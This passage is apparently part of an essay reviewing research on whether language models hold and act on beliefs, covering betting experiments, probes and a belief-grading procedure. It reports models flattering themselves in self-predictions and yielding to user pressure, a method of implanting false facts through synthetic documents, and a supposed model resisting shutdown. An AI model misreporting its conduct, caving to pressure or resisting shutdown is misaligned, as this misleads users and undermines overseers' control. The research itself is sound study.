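A risk-neutral agent would apply the same cut-off to all three. If the gain is r points for every point at risk, the cut-off is 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder used values of r that gave cut-offs of 33.3, 20, 10 and 5 per cent.

Their model of a yes-or-no decision is:

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · logit(z)

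Here a = 1 means acting, for example by accepting the bet, and logit(z) is the natural logarithm of the odds, z/(1 − z). β measures how sharply the decision depends on z, and α moves the cut-off. Suppose a language model has β = 3 and α = 2.08 for the 2-to-1 bet.

1. The model is equally likely to accept or decline when 2.08 + 3 · logit(z) = 0. That makes logit(z) about −0.69, so its cut-off is z ≈ 0.33, just where a risk-neutral agent's would be.
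2. If z is 0.6, the odds are 1.5 and logit(z) is about 0.41.
3. The right-hand side is then about 3.30, and the probability of accepting is 1/(1 + e^−3.30), or about 0.96.

At z = 0.2 the same model would accept about 11 per cent of the time. A model with the same cut-off but β = 1 would accept 75 per cent of the time at 0.6 and 33 per cent at 0.2. Its choices would still depend on z, but much less reliably. The weaker models showed this kind of noisy relationship, and the strongest came close to a sharp threshold.

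The researchers fitted these numbers on some of the cases and made predictions about others. They inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable of the nine models, the predictions ranked between 80 and 95 per cent of pairs of cases correctly, where chance would give 50, and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in responses. Less capable models scored much lower. Predictions for the most capable models stayed accurate even when the researchers fitted the numbers on two domains and two wordings and predicted decisions in the third domain under the third wording.

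Adding a second hidden number made no detectable difference. All sixteen responses here are written answers to a question about one uncertain event, so a single number has much less to summarise than it did for Ana and Tom. Their responses included driving, planning and surprise, and a single average described them poorly.

For the best models, asking for a probability gave researchers more than 90 per cent of the above-chance predictive accuracy they could get from all the other responses. This is the strongest evidence so far that a capable model's stated probability helps predict what it will choose.

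Framing effects also shrank as models improved. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to act under an equivalent threshold, while the cut-offs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra were close to those in its instructions. Reluctance to bet isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone who dislikes risk might show it too. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even the weaker models have degrees of belief, but don't hold them as probabilities. The numbers these models state and the decisions they make both rise with z, but on different scales.

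Every prompt asked the model to reason before answering, so the coherence could also come from a capable model working out a probability from scratch each time and then applying the rule. This would be a reliable skill, but perhaps not a belief the model already had, just as someone who has to work out that 112 isn't divisible by 3 may not have believed it beforehand.

Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case five separate times, and took five probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's estimates for a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Answers given after one piece of reasoning helped predict decisions made after another, but usually less well than answers given after the same reasoning did. So part of a model's view of a case is stable, and the rest forms as it reasons. This supports attributing some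 beliefs to a particular conversation rather than to the model's weights.

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that successful prediction alone doesn't establish belief. In a blog post, *do llms have beliefs*, Wilder points out that a system can be perfectly predictable without believing anything. By an interpretationist standard, a system has beliefs if we can predict it by supposing that it believes roughly what it should, given its information. Someone who thinks belief requires experience can accept all the numerical results and still doubt that the model believes anything.

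### Bets, searches and declined questions

Earlier models did worse. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They measured each model's confidence that an event would happen, both by asking it and by reading off the probability it gave to answering "true". Then they showed the model the market's odds and told it to bet in line with its beliefs.

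At most 79 per cent of any model's bets were on the side its confidence favoured, and the GPT models bet on the wrong side more often than not. GPT-4o and both Gemini models had bet perfectly on a fair coin, so difficulty with the task doesn't explain this. The market's odds are evidence too, and a model that starts at 80 per cent might sensibly move to 60 after seeing a market at 50. It should still bet that the event will happen, but bet less.

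In a second experiment, models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool that they knew to be reliable. They tended to search more when they were less confident, but the link was only moderate for most models and absent in some cases. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. Across the experiments, calibration had an average correlation of only .17 with acting consistently, so a well-calibrated model can still fail to act on its confidence.

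The contrast with Smolin and Wilder's results is probably due to newer models, but the methods differ too. Pal and colleagues compared each bet with a separate measure of confidence, whereas a hidden variable allows for noise in both. The decisions in Smolin and Wilder's tests also came with simple, explicit rules, and none showed the model anyone else's estimate.

Declining to answer is a useful test because the right policy is easy to calculate. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 80 per cent. At 60 per cent, it loses 1 point on average (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4). *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models gave useful estimates of their own uncertainty but mostly kept answering when the penalties were high.

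*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that models differ greatly in how readily they decline to answer. On one set of factual questions, GPT-4o declined 65 per cent of those it had earlier got right and 85 per cent of those it had got wrong. For Alibaba's Qwen 3 235B, the figures were 7 and 13 per cent. Both models declined more often on questions they had got wrong, but Qwen declined so rarely that the fact that it answered a question is little evidence of how sure it was.

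It is hard to tell from such failures whether a model has misjudged the probability or misused it. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the two by telling models which penalties to apply and using tasks with known correct probabilities. If a model then states the correct probability but chooses badly, the fault is in how it acts on its belief, whereas a wrong probability is a fault in the belief itself.

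### Keeping to a claim under pressure

A belief should also persist through a conversation in which nobody offers evidence against it. In their third experiment, Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were incorrect and checked whether they were more likely to back down when they were less confident. Models generally were, to a moderate degree, though some gave up answers they were confident of while defending others they doubted.

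In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) applied much more pressure. They chose five claims that most people would never reconsider, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Earth is round. A user asserted the opposite and kept pressing for up to 20 turns, sometimes appealing to friendship and sometimes to scepticism. A typical sceptical argument was that the model had only learned patterns in text, so it couldn't really know that the Moon landings happened. The user never gave evidence about the landings themselves.

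Every model the researchers tested gave way at some point. Models from October 2025 typically did so within three to eight turns, and GPT-4o went on to describe how horizons would look on a flat Earth. Models from February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, largely resisted the appeals to friendship but eventually yielded to arguments about how they had acquired their knowledge. Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models treat these claims as positions to defend with reasons, and withdraw them when they have no reasons left. Most people, by contrast, would keep believing that 2 + 2 = 4 even if they couldn't answer a sceptic's arguments.

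However, the researchers scored the dialogues strictly. They ran each one five times and recorded a failure at any turn where the model withdrew the claim or suspended judgement in at least one run. A model could therefore maintain the claim at 99 of 100 opportunities and still have a recorded failure. In an earlier supplement that used fewer turns, Sokol and colleagues had reported no failures for GPT-5.2. Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief* require only *fairly* stable dispositions, and the newer models may well meet that standard for the shape of the Earth.

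It is also unclear how much else changes when a model concedes a claim under pressure. Someone in a philosophy seminar may concede that they can't prove they have hands, yet go on using them as before. The supplement describes a similar case in which GPT-5.2, which the researchers had instructed to be friendly, responded to long pressure by putting its credence in the Moon landings at 50 per cent "to represent withholding". To test this, the user could have asked it to plan a museum exhibition about the 1960s. If the plan included the landings without comment, the model would have changed what it said about them but not much else.

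Sokol and colleagues didn't test claims less central to the rest of what a model says, so we don't know whether models are any less likely to give up "2 + 2 = 4" than a minor fact. They also didn't put people through the same script, so we don't know how many people would say something odd by the twentieth turn.

### What models say about their own conduct and reasons

A model can also make statements about itself, such as that it wouldn't give in to pressure. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared such statements with how models from six companies behaved on nine evaluations. In one evaluation, a user disputed a model's correct answers in various school and university subjects, and the researchers recorded how often the model abandoned its answers in each subject. They then checked whether the model could predict which subjects it gave way in most often.

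Models' descriptions of their own conduct mostly failed to predict what they did, with an average correlation of .04 across the evaluations. Showing them the exact questions raised this to .24, but asking what "capable AI agents in general" would do worked about as well (.28). Other models' predictions about themselves matched a given model's behaviour better still (.35). Larger and newer models were better in some respects at predicting the behaviour of AI systems, but weren't detectably better at predicting their own.

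Models also gave more flattering answers about themselves than about AI agents in general. Their estimates of how often they would do something harmful were 15 percentage points lower. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that people shouldn't be reassured when a model says "I would not".

These findings concern a model's beliefs about itself and don't show that it fails to act on its beliefs about bridges or kidney disease. A model that wrongly predicts it will stand firm may simply be mistaken about itself, as Michael was about the cherries. Its prediction may also be less binding than Colin's avowal about the housework, because the model may start its next conversation with no record of what it said.

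Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose training models so that their descriptions of themselves match what they do. Blandfort and Pawar tried something similar by training a model on records of its own behaviour. This improved some of the model's predictions but also changed its behaviour, so the model was partly describing how it used to behave.

Models report the reasons for particular choices somewhat more accurately. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options, such as two drugs that each scored low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could keep taking them. Neither option was better on every attribute. The models also named the attribute that had mattered most.

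From each model's choices, the researchers estimated how much weight it gave to each attribute. An attribute's contribution to a choice is its weight multiplied by the difference between the two drugs on that attribute. Suppose a model gives efficacy a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1. If the drug it picks is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety, efficacy contributes 1.5 and safety contributes 2, so safety counts as the main reason for the choice.

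The estimated weights predicted 80 per cent of choices on new problems. The reason the model named matched the estimated main reason 61 per cent of the time, ranging from 37 per cent for GPT-5-nano without extended reasoning when choosing software to 85 per cent for GPT-5-mini with extended reasoning when choosing policies. When packaging symmetry was one of the attributes, it almost never drove the models' choices, and they almost never named it.

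Some of the mismatch may come from the question. In the example above, a model that answered "efficacy" would be wrong about this choice but right about what it generally gives the most weight. Freedman and Toni describe their results as evidence of "superficial belief", borrowing from Schwitzgebel's account. The models had consistent priorities but could only partly report them.

### States inside the model

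A representationalist will want to know whether anything in the model corresponds to the belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for deciding whether an internal state counts as a belief.

- **Accuracy:** the state generally matches the truth on subjects where we would expect the model to know it.
- **Coherence:** the states fit together, so that one representing P as true goes with one representing not-P as false.
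- **Uniformity:** the model represents truth in the same way whether the subject is chemistry or geography.
- **Use:** the model relies on the state, as it would on a belief, in working out what to write.

Use is the criterion most closely related to whether models act on what they state, and Yamin and colleagues test it without examining the models' internal states. Uniformity matters because researchers usually find these states by training a probe on sentences they already know to be true or false. If the model represented truth differently in each subject, the probe wouldn't help with a sentence whose truth the researchers didn't know. Herrmann and Levinstein reported some weak evidence against uniformity.

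Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, found more encouraging results. In large models, probes distinguished true sentences from false ones well, and the model's behaviour changed reliably when the researchers shifted its activity along the direction a probe had found. Coherence was moderate. Probes trained on varied material found directions that worked across subjects, which suggests that the earlier evidence against uniformity may have come partly from training probes on narrow material.

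The result about use is important because it comes from intervention, not just observation. But artificially changing a state can alter a model's behaviour even if the model makes little use of that state in ordinary conditions, so it would help to know whether natural variation in the state goes with variation in choices. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by scoring how strongly a model represented two competing beliefs before it acted. The scores differed between the actions. Models usually took the less typical action only when the belief behind it clearly dominated, though in one task the scores for a Llama model overlapped heavily.

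Researchers can also give a model a new belief and see how far it spreads. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts in models. They tested whether a model used the fact in distantly related problems, whether it kept to the fact when challenged, and whether probes could distinguish the fact from things the model had learned normally. Putting the fact in the prompt, or editing the model's weights directly, produced only shallow acceptance. Training the model on many invented documents that took the fact for granted often worked much better, and facts implanted this way behaved much like ordinary knowledge. Facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained fragile, and probes could distinguish them.

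This experiment tests more of the dispositions associated with a belief than most do. Its results suggest that how deeply a model holds a belief is a matter of degree, as we would expect if believing itself is.

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) starts with a different part of the profile, first-person reactions. Training small models on these reactions also changed how confident the models said they were, how often they answered "I don't know", and how large a share they claimed in a negotiation, mostly in the same direction across three models. So responses that typically go together in people also changed together in the models. The models could have learned these links from human writing without feeling any of the reactions.

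### Feelings and long tasks

None of the tests of stated probabilities measured anything like an emotional reaction. Researchers could do this by tracking a model's emotion vector for surprise, which should be more active after a 95 per cent forecast fails than after a 55 per cent forecast fails. The hidden degree of belief, z, should predict how active the vector is. If it did, z would explain something besides the model's written answers.

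A more practical gap is how models act over long tasks, since they now often work for hours on their own. Smolin and Wilder name this as the next thing to study. In their experiments, as in those of Yamin and colleagues, all the evidence was in the prompt when the model made its choice. Ben's trouble is that he doesn't have the email about the bridge in front of him when he drives. He would pass a test like theirs, because he would answer correctly if someone handed him the email and asked which road to take.

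The evidence on longer tasks is thinner and less favourable. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* found that all the models it tested were overconfident about whether they would succeed, and that several leading ones became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) found that, in a version of chess with hidden information, a model's stated belief and its move could disagree at the moment it moved.

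*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) separates three explanations for a bad move: the agent is wrong about where it is, it prefers the wrong outcome, or it fails to act on beliefs and preferences that are sound. The study covers 3,194 decisions by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in a simple grid where the best move is always known. Probes estimate the agent's beliefs from its internal activity, before and after it reasons.

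The same approach would work for an agent that plans deliveries. Suppose it reads on Monday that the bridge is closed, handles two hundred other messages, and on Thursday sends a van across the bridge. When asked, it still says the bridge is closed. If a probe finds the same answer in its activity while it plans the route, the agent has the information and isn't using it. If the probe finds nothing until someone asks, the agent is more like Ben.

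## How to grade and word an attribution of belief

A delivery agent says a bridge is closed but sends a van across it, and a dispatcher has to decide whether to let the agent plan tomorrow's routes. Telling her that the agent believes the bridge is closed would mislead her, and so would telling her that it doesn't, because she needs to know when the agent uses the information. "It believes the bridge is closed" would be enough for someone who only wanted to know what the agent would tell a driver.

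### Two roles for belief attributions

In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, Schwitzgebel distinguishes two roles of belief attributions. In the testimonial role, an attribution reports what someone would say, much like indirect quotation. In the predictive-explanatory role, it helps us predict or explain what the person does apart from speaking. One attribution normally serves both roles. For example, if you believe your car is in Lot 30, you will say so and walk there.

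In divided cases, the two roles lead to different answers. Daniel, the graduate student who defers to engineers, would say he believes that the working poor deserve equal respect. His grandmother, who has watched how he treats people, might ask whether he *really* believes it, even though she already knows what he would say. After a series of disappointing jobs under horrible bosses, Daniel might come to share her doubt and say at sixty that he hadn't believed it deep down at thirty.

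Using either role to decide every case creates a problem. If only testimony counts, the grandmother's question makes no sense. But Daniel may have to say "I judge" where he would naturally say "I believe" if conduct counts too, and Schwitzgebel accepts this as a drawback of his own proposal.

People also use some attributions of belief to pressure others to conform. *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition* compares Sally, who we expect to look for her marble in a basket, with George, a conspiracy theorist. If Sally looks in a box instead, we conclude that we were wrong about what she believed. If George admits to an interviewer that a central claim of his group's theory is false, the other members may accuse him of disloyalty. "George believes the theory" was partly a demand that he support it, so it doesn't reliably predict what he will do when the group isn't watching.

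### The procedure

1. **Fix the proposition and the believer.** "Juliet believes in equality" could be about intelligence, beauty or legal rights. For a language model, say whether the believer is the model in general, one conversation or a persona.
2. **Say what the attribution is for.** Name the decision that depends on it and the person who has to make it.
3. **List the central behavioural, cognitive and affective dispositions.** Their importance varies with the proposition. Schwitzgebel mentions the mathematical claim that a line segment has as many points as the whole of space. Inferences matter most here, and few people have any feelings about it.
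4. **Gather evidence on each disposition in several settings.** Where there is no evidence, leave a gap instead of a score of zero. This often applies to feelings, which an observer can't see.
5. **Set aside excused deviations,** such as stingy Joe's silence about his beer.
6. **Report the pattern.** Add a one-word verdict only if the responses that matter for the decision mostly point the same way.

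An attribution of belief should say when the person responds like a believer. "Juliet argues for racial equality but expects less of her black students" is clearer than "Juliet believes in equality in one sense but not in another". Schwitzgebel objects to labelling two types of belief, partly because people don't normally add such labels, so the plain word "believes" would become ambiguous. Juliet may also find a description of the pattern easier to accept than being told flatly that she doesn't believe what she says.

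### Juliet in a debate and in the classroom

Suppose a debating society wants to know which side Juliet would take on whether all races are equally intelligent, and a black student wants advice on whether to take her class. The table gives invented scores for how closely Juliet's responses match those of someone who believes all races are equally intelligent. Each set of weights adds up to 1.

| Response | Kind | Score | Weight for the debate | Weight for the class |
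|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asserting equality and defending it | Behavioural | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Drawing general conclusions from it | Cognitive | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Feeling shocked by openly racist remarks | Affective | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Marking and treating students alike | Behavioural | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Judging individuals' ability without bias | Cognitive | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Being no more surprised when a black student excels | Affective | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |

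To get each total, we multiply each score by its weight and add the results:

Debate: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.76

Class: 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.37

The weights reflect how much each response matters to the person asking. The society mainly wants to know what Juliet will say and how she will argue for it. It has a little reason to care how she treats people, because she might underrate a black opponent. The student will be affected by Juliet's marking and first impressions. Her public statements still have some value to the student, who could cite them when disputing a mark.

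So it is fair to answer "yes, she believes it" for the society and "no, she doesn't" for the student. The "no" means only that Juliet falls well short of believing in equal intelligence. Her score of 0.37 for equality doesn't imply a score of 0.63 for the view that black people are less intelligent, because that view has its own profile of dispositions, including asserting it and agreeing with others who do, which Juliet lacks.

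The totals are not probabilities either, and there is no fixed cutoff between yes and no. If another teacher offers the same course, even a mild doubt about Juliet may be enough reason to choose the other teacher. If the course is compulsory, the verdict is of little use, but the pattern still helps because the student could ask for anonymous marking. That would address the problem with Juliet's grading but not the way she steers discussion.

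### A dangerous prescription

*Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) lists errors that a model made when giving medical advice. In one, the model proposed SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, to a patient already taking ibuprofen and wrote that there were no major interactions, although taking the two together raises the risk of bleeding in the stomach or gut. Suppose another model correctly describes the combination as dangerous when asked, but then writes a treatment schedule that includes both drugs.

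The schedule may be consistent with what the model said, because doctors sometimes accept a risky combination and add a drug that protects the stomach. If the schedule includes such a drug and gives the reason, the model is acting on what it said. If the schedule ignores the risk, there are at least three possible explanations. The model may fail to retrieve the information when it writes schedules. It may be playing a role, for example if asked to write as a careless doctor for a training exercise. Or it may only partly believe the combination is dangerous. Each explanation predicts different results when we change the task.

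| Test | Failure of retrieval | Role | Partial belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a reminder of the bleeding risk to the patient's notes | Removes the combination | Keeps it while the role lasts | Removes it in some cases only |
| Say that the exercise is over and a real patient will follow the schedule | Keeps it | Removes it | Changes little |
| Ask the model to check a colleague's prescription, or to explain why a patient is bleeding | Uses the information when the task brings it to mind | Uses it consistently outside the role | Uses it in some tasks but not others, even after a reminder |

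Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, describe a more precise test of retrieval, which they ran on 13 models with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could reproduce it in its original context. It counted as known only if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it, including reversed ones. For example, a model might correctly answer where the band Oasis played its first gig, but not which band played its first gig at that club. The leading models had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but couldn't recall 25 to 33 per cent without reasoning first. Across models, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly. We could therefore let the drug model reason before it writes the schedule, and ask it which painkillers are risky with SSRIs.

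The way we test for a belief affects the result. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) tested six models on cases such as a woman with severe kidney disease who was taking a high dose of the diabetes drug metformin. When a statement described such a treatment as unsafe and gave the reason, nearly all the models agreed almost every time. But when they had to judge whether the patient would benefit as expected, they were right only 4 per cent of the time on average. These models are now old, but pairing the questions is still useful. The gap probably exaggerates the conflict, because recognising a danger that someone has just described is easier than recalling it. The scoring also counted "neutral" as wrong and accepted only the answer that the case notes contradicted the expected benefit, although an unsafe dose of metformin might still lower the woman's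 blood sugar. A fairer test would use an open question about risks, followed by a request for a treatment schedule.

The information may also be missing or weak. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) tested models from memory and then with a relevant passage. Larger models scored 18.3 percentage points higher than smaller ones on which conditions a drug treats, but only 5.0 points higher on when a patient shouldn't take it. If our model is often wrong about the danger without a passage, its one correct warning may have been luck.

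A failure to retrieve information can't explain a mistake if the model has just written down the right information. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, tested nine models on 2,005 decisions about cancer treatment. In 3 to 9 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the reasoning contained the correct next step but the model didn't commit to it in its final answer. Zhang and colleagues call these failures of decision. Some may have a simpler explanation, because the model may have considered the step and rejected it for a reason.

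Smith and colleagues recommend testing whether a model is playing a role by putting it in closely related situations and seeing how its behaviour changes. Their example is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. Similarly, a model that schedules both drugs no matter who will use the schedule may be following a habit rather than playing a careless doctor.

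For partial belief, we could adapt the tests in *Believe It or Not* to see whether the model considers the danger in distantly related tasks and stands by its warning when challenged. We could also borrow a method from Freedman and Toni, who removed one attribute of the drugs from a problem, or made it equal for both, to see whether a model's choice changed. If the model chooses the same antidepressant after we remove ibuprofen from the patient's notes, the interaction probably plays no part in that choice.

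These explanations can overlap. On a dispositional account, a model that often fails to retrieve the danger only partly believes in it, as Ben does with the bridge. Separating the explanations still matters because a reminder in the notes might fix a retrieval failure but wouldn't help if the model ignored the danger even when it was in view. For a hospital, the wording should be "the model states the danger when asked but doesn't reliably apply it when writing schedules". For a student who only wants to check a fact before an exam, "it knows the combination is dangerous" may be enough.

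### A model that says it is conscious

Suppose a model says, "I believe I am conscious." We need to ask separately whether it has this belief, whether the belief is true, and how people should treat the model in either case.

We can use the conditions for belief* to grade the belief, since they don't assume that the model has experiences. The model should give the same answer in different wordings and languages, and it should draw the obvious conclusions. If the only person it is chatting with asks how many participants are conscious, it should say two. If it says elsewhere that no machine is conscious, or drops the claim as soon as a user objects, it meets the conditions poorly. Saying that it is conscious is weak evidence on its own, because people constantly write about their own experiences and a model can imitate them. Developers may also have trained the model to make such claims or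 to avoid them.

Evidence that a model believes something is not by itself evidence that the belief is true. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that everyday practice gives us some reason to attribute undemanding states, such as beliefs, to language models, but that we should be more cautious about attributing consciousness. So we could reasonably say that a model believes it is conscious and still doubt that it is. A model's claim to be conscious would be evidence that it is only if conscious models were more likely to make the claim than nonconscious ones, and a model trained on human writing might make it either way.

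On a narrow dispositional account, a model could fully believe that it is conscious and be wrong. On Schwitzgebel's wide account, only something with experiences can fully believe anything, so anything that fully believes it is conscious is right. But we can't use this to show that a model is conscious, because we would have to know that it was conscious before we could say that it fully believed it.

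How people should treat the model depends on both whether it believes it is conscious and whether it is. Even a false belief could lead it to resist being shut down, or to tell a lonely user that it suffers when she leaves. Its developers therefore have reason to find out whether it has the belief, even if they are sure it is not conscious. The model's opinion of itself doesn't settle whether anything can be bad for it, because that depends on its experiences or interests. A conscious model that sincerely denied being conscious would deserve as much consideration as one that said it was. Consciousness alone wouldn't show that things can be bad for the model, since a being might have experiences but never an unpleasant one.

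People will have to decide how to treat such models while still unsure whether the models are conscious. Easy precautions, such as letting a model end an abusive conversation, need less evidence than burdensome ones.

### Common errors

An attribution of belief should take both speech and behaviour into account. Speech is the easiest evidence to collect, so it is easy to count nothing else, but anyone who judged the drug model by its warning alone would trust it with schedules. The sixteenth-century philosopher Wang Yangming held that people who don't act on a moral truth don't really know it. Schwitzgebel is more lenient and suggests that sincere avowals may deserve "half or quarter credit", especially if the person feels guilt or shame at falling short.

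A single lapse is weak evidence against an attribution of belief. When Schwitzgebel hears that John has replaced Georgia as head of department, many of his dispositions change at once. He will put forms in John's box and take questions to John. If he then goes to the head's office once looking for Georgia, that barely affects how well he matches the profile of someone who believes John is head. We would need to see more lapses, preferably of different kinds, before calling him an in-between believer.

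Averaging can hide the pattern, as it did for Ana and Tom. With equal weights, Juliet's total is 0.55, and neither the society nor the student can learn what they need to know from it.

Someone who likes Juliet could also choose weights that make her look good. To guard against this, we can set the weights before seeing the scores and give a reason for each that refers to the decision. We can also check how far the weights can change before the verdict does. The three lines about everyday conduct have scores of 0.2 or 0.3, and the other three have scores of 0.8 or 0.9. If the everyday lines carry more than two thirds of the weight, Juliet's total is below 0.5 however we divide the weights within each group. If they carry less than half, it is above 0.5. Between a half and two thirds, it can fall on either side, and we should describe the pattern without giving a verdict. In the example, the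 everyday lines carry 0.2 of the weight for the debate and 0.8 for the class, so small changes to the weights would not alter either verdict.

### Whether this makes belief a matter of convenience

Our purposes affect whether someone counts as believing something only in cases that Schwitzgebel calls "antecedently open", where the facts allow more than one reasonable classification. This means that people don't believe whatever it suits us to say they believe. For example, even if a cheese merchant would benefit from your believing that the moon is made of cheese, you have almost none of the relevant dispositions, and no sensible weighting of those dispositions would make you count as believing it.

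Juliet's scores don't depend on who is asking either. The debating society and the student can agree on every line of the table, and each can see why the other gets a different answer. If they still disagree after spelling out what they mean, they probably disagree about how Juliet behaves, and they can look for more evidence.

Juliet also can't choose whichever purpose flatters her. If a student complains about unfair marks, the question is how she judges and marks students, and her willingness to argue for equality in a debate doesn't answer it. The choice of purpose can still be unfair if only powerful people get to make it. For example, a department that asked only what its professors would say in public would never find out how Juliet treats her students, though the students already know.

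The objection is stronger if beliefs are stored representations or some other natural kind. There would then be a fact about whether Juliet had the belief, and our purposes couldn't change it. A representationalist could still use the procedure to gather evidence, but would deny that "yes" and "no" could be equally correct answers to one question about what is in her mind. The student could accept that criticism and still have good reason to avoid Juliet's class.
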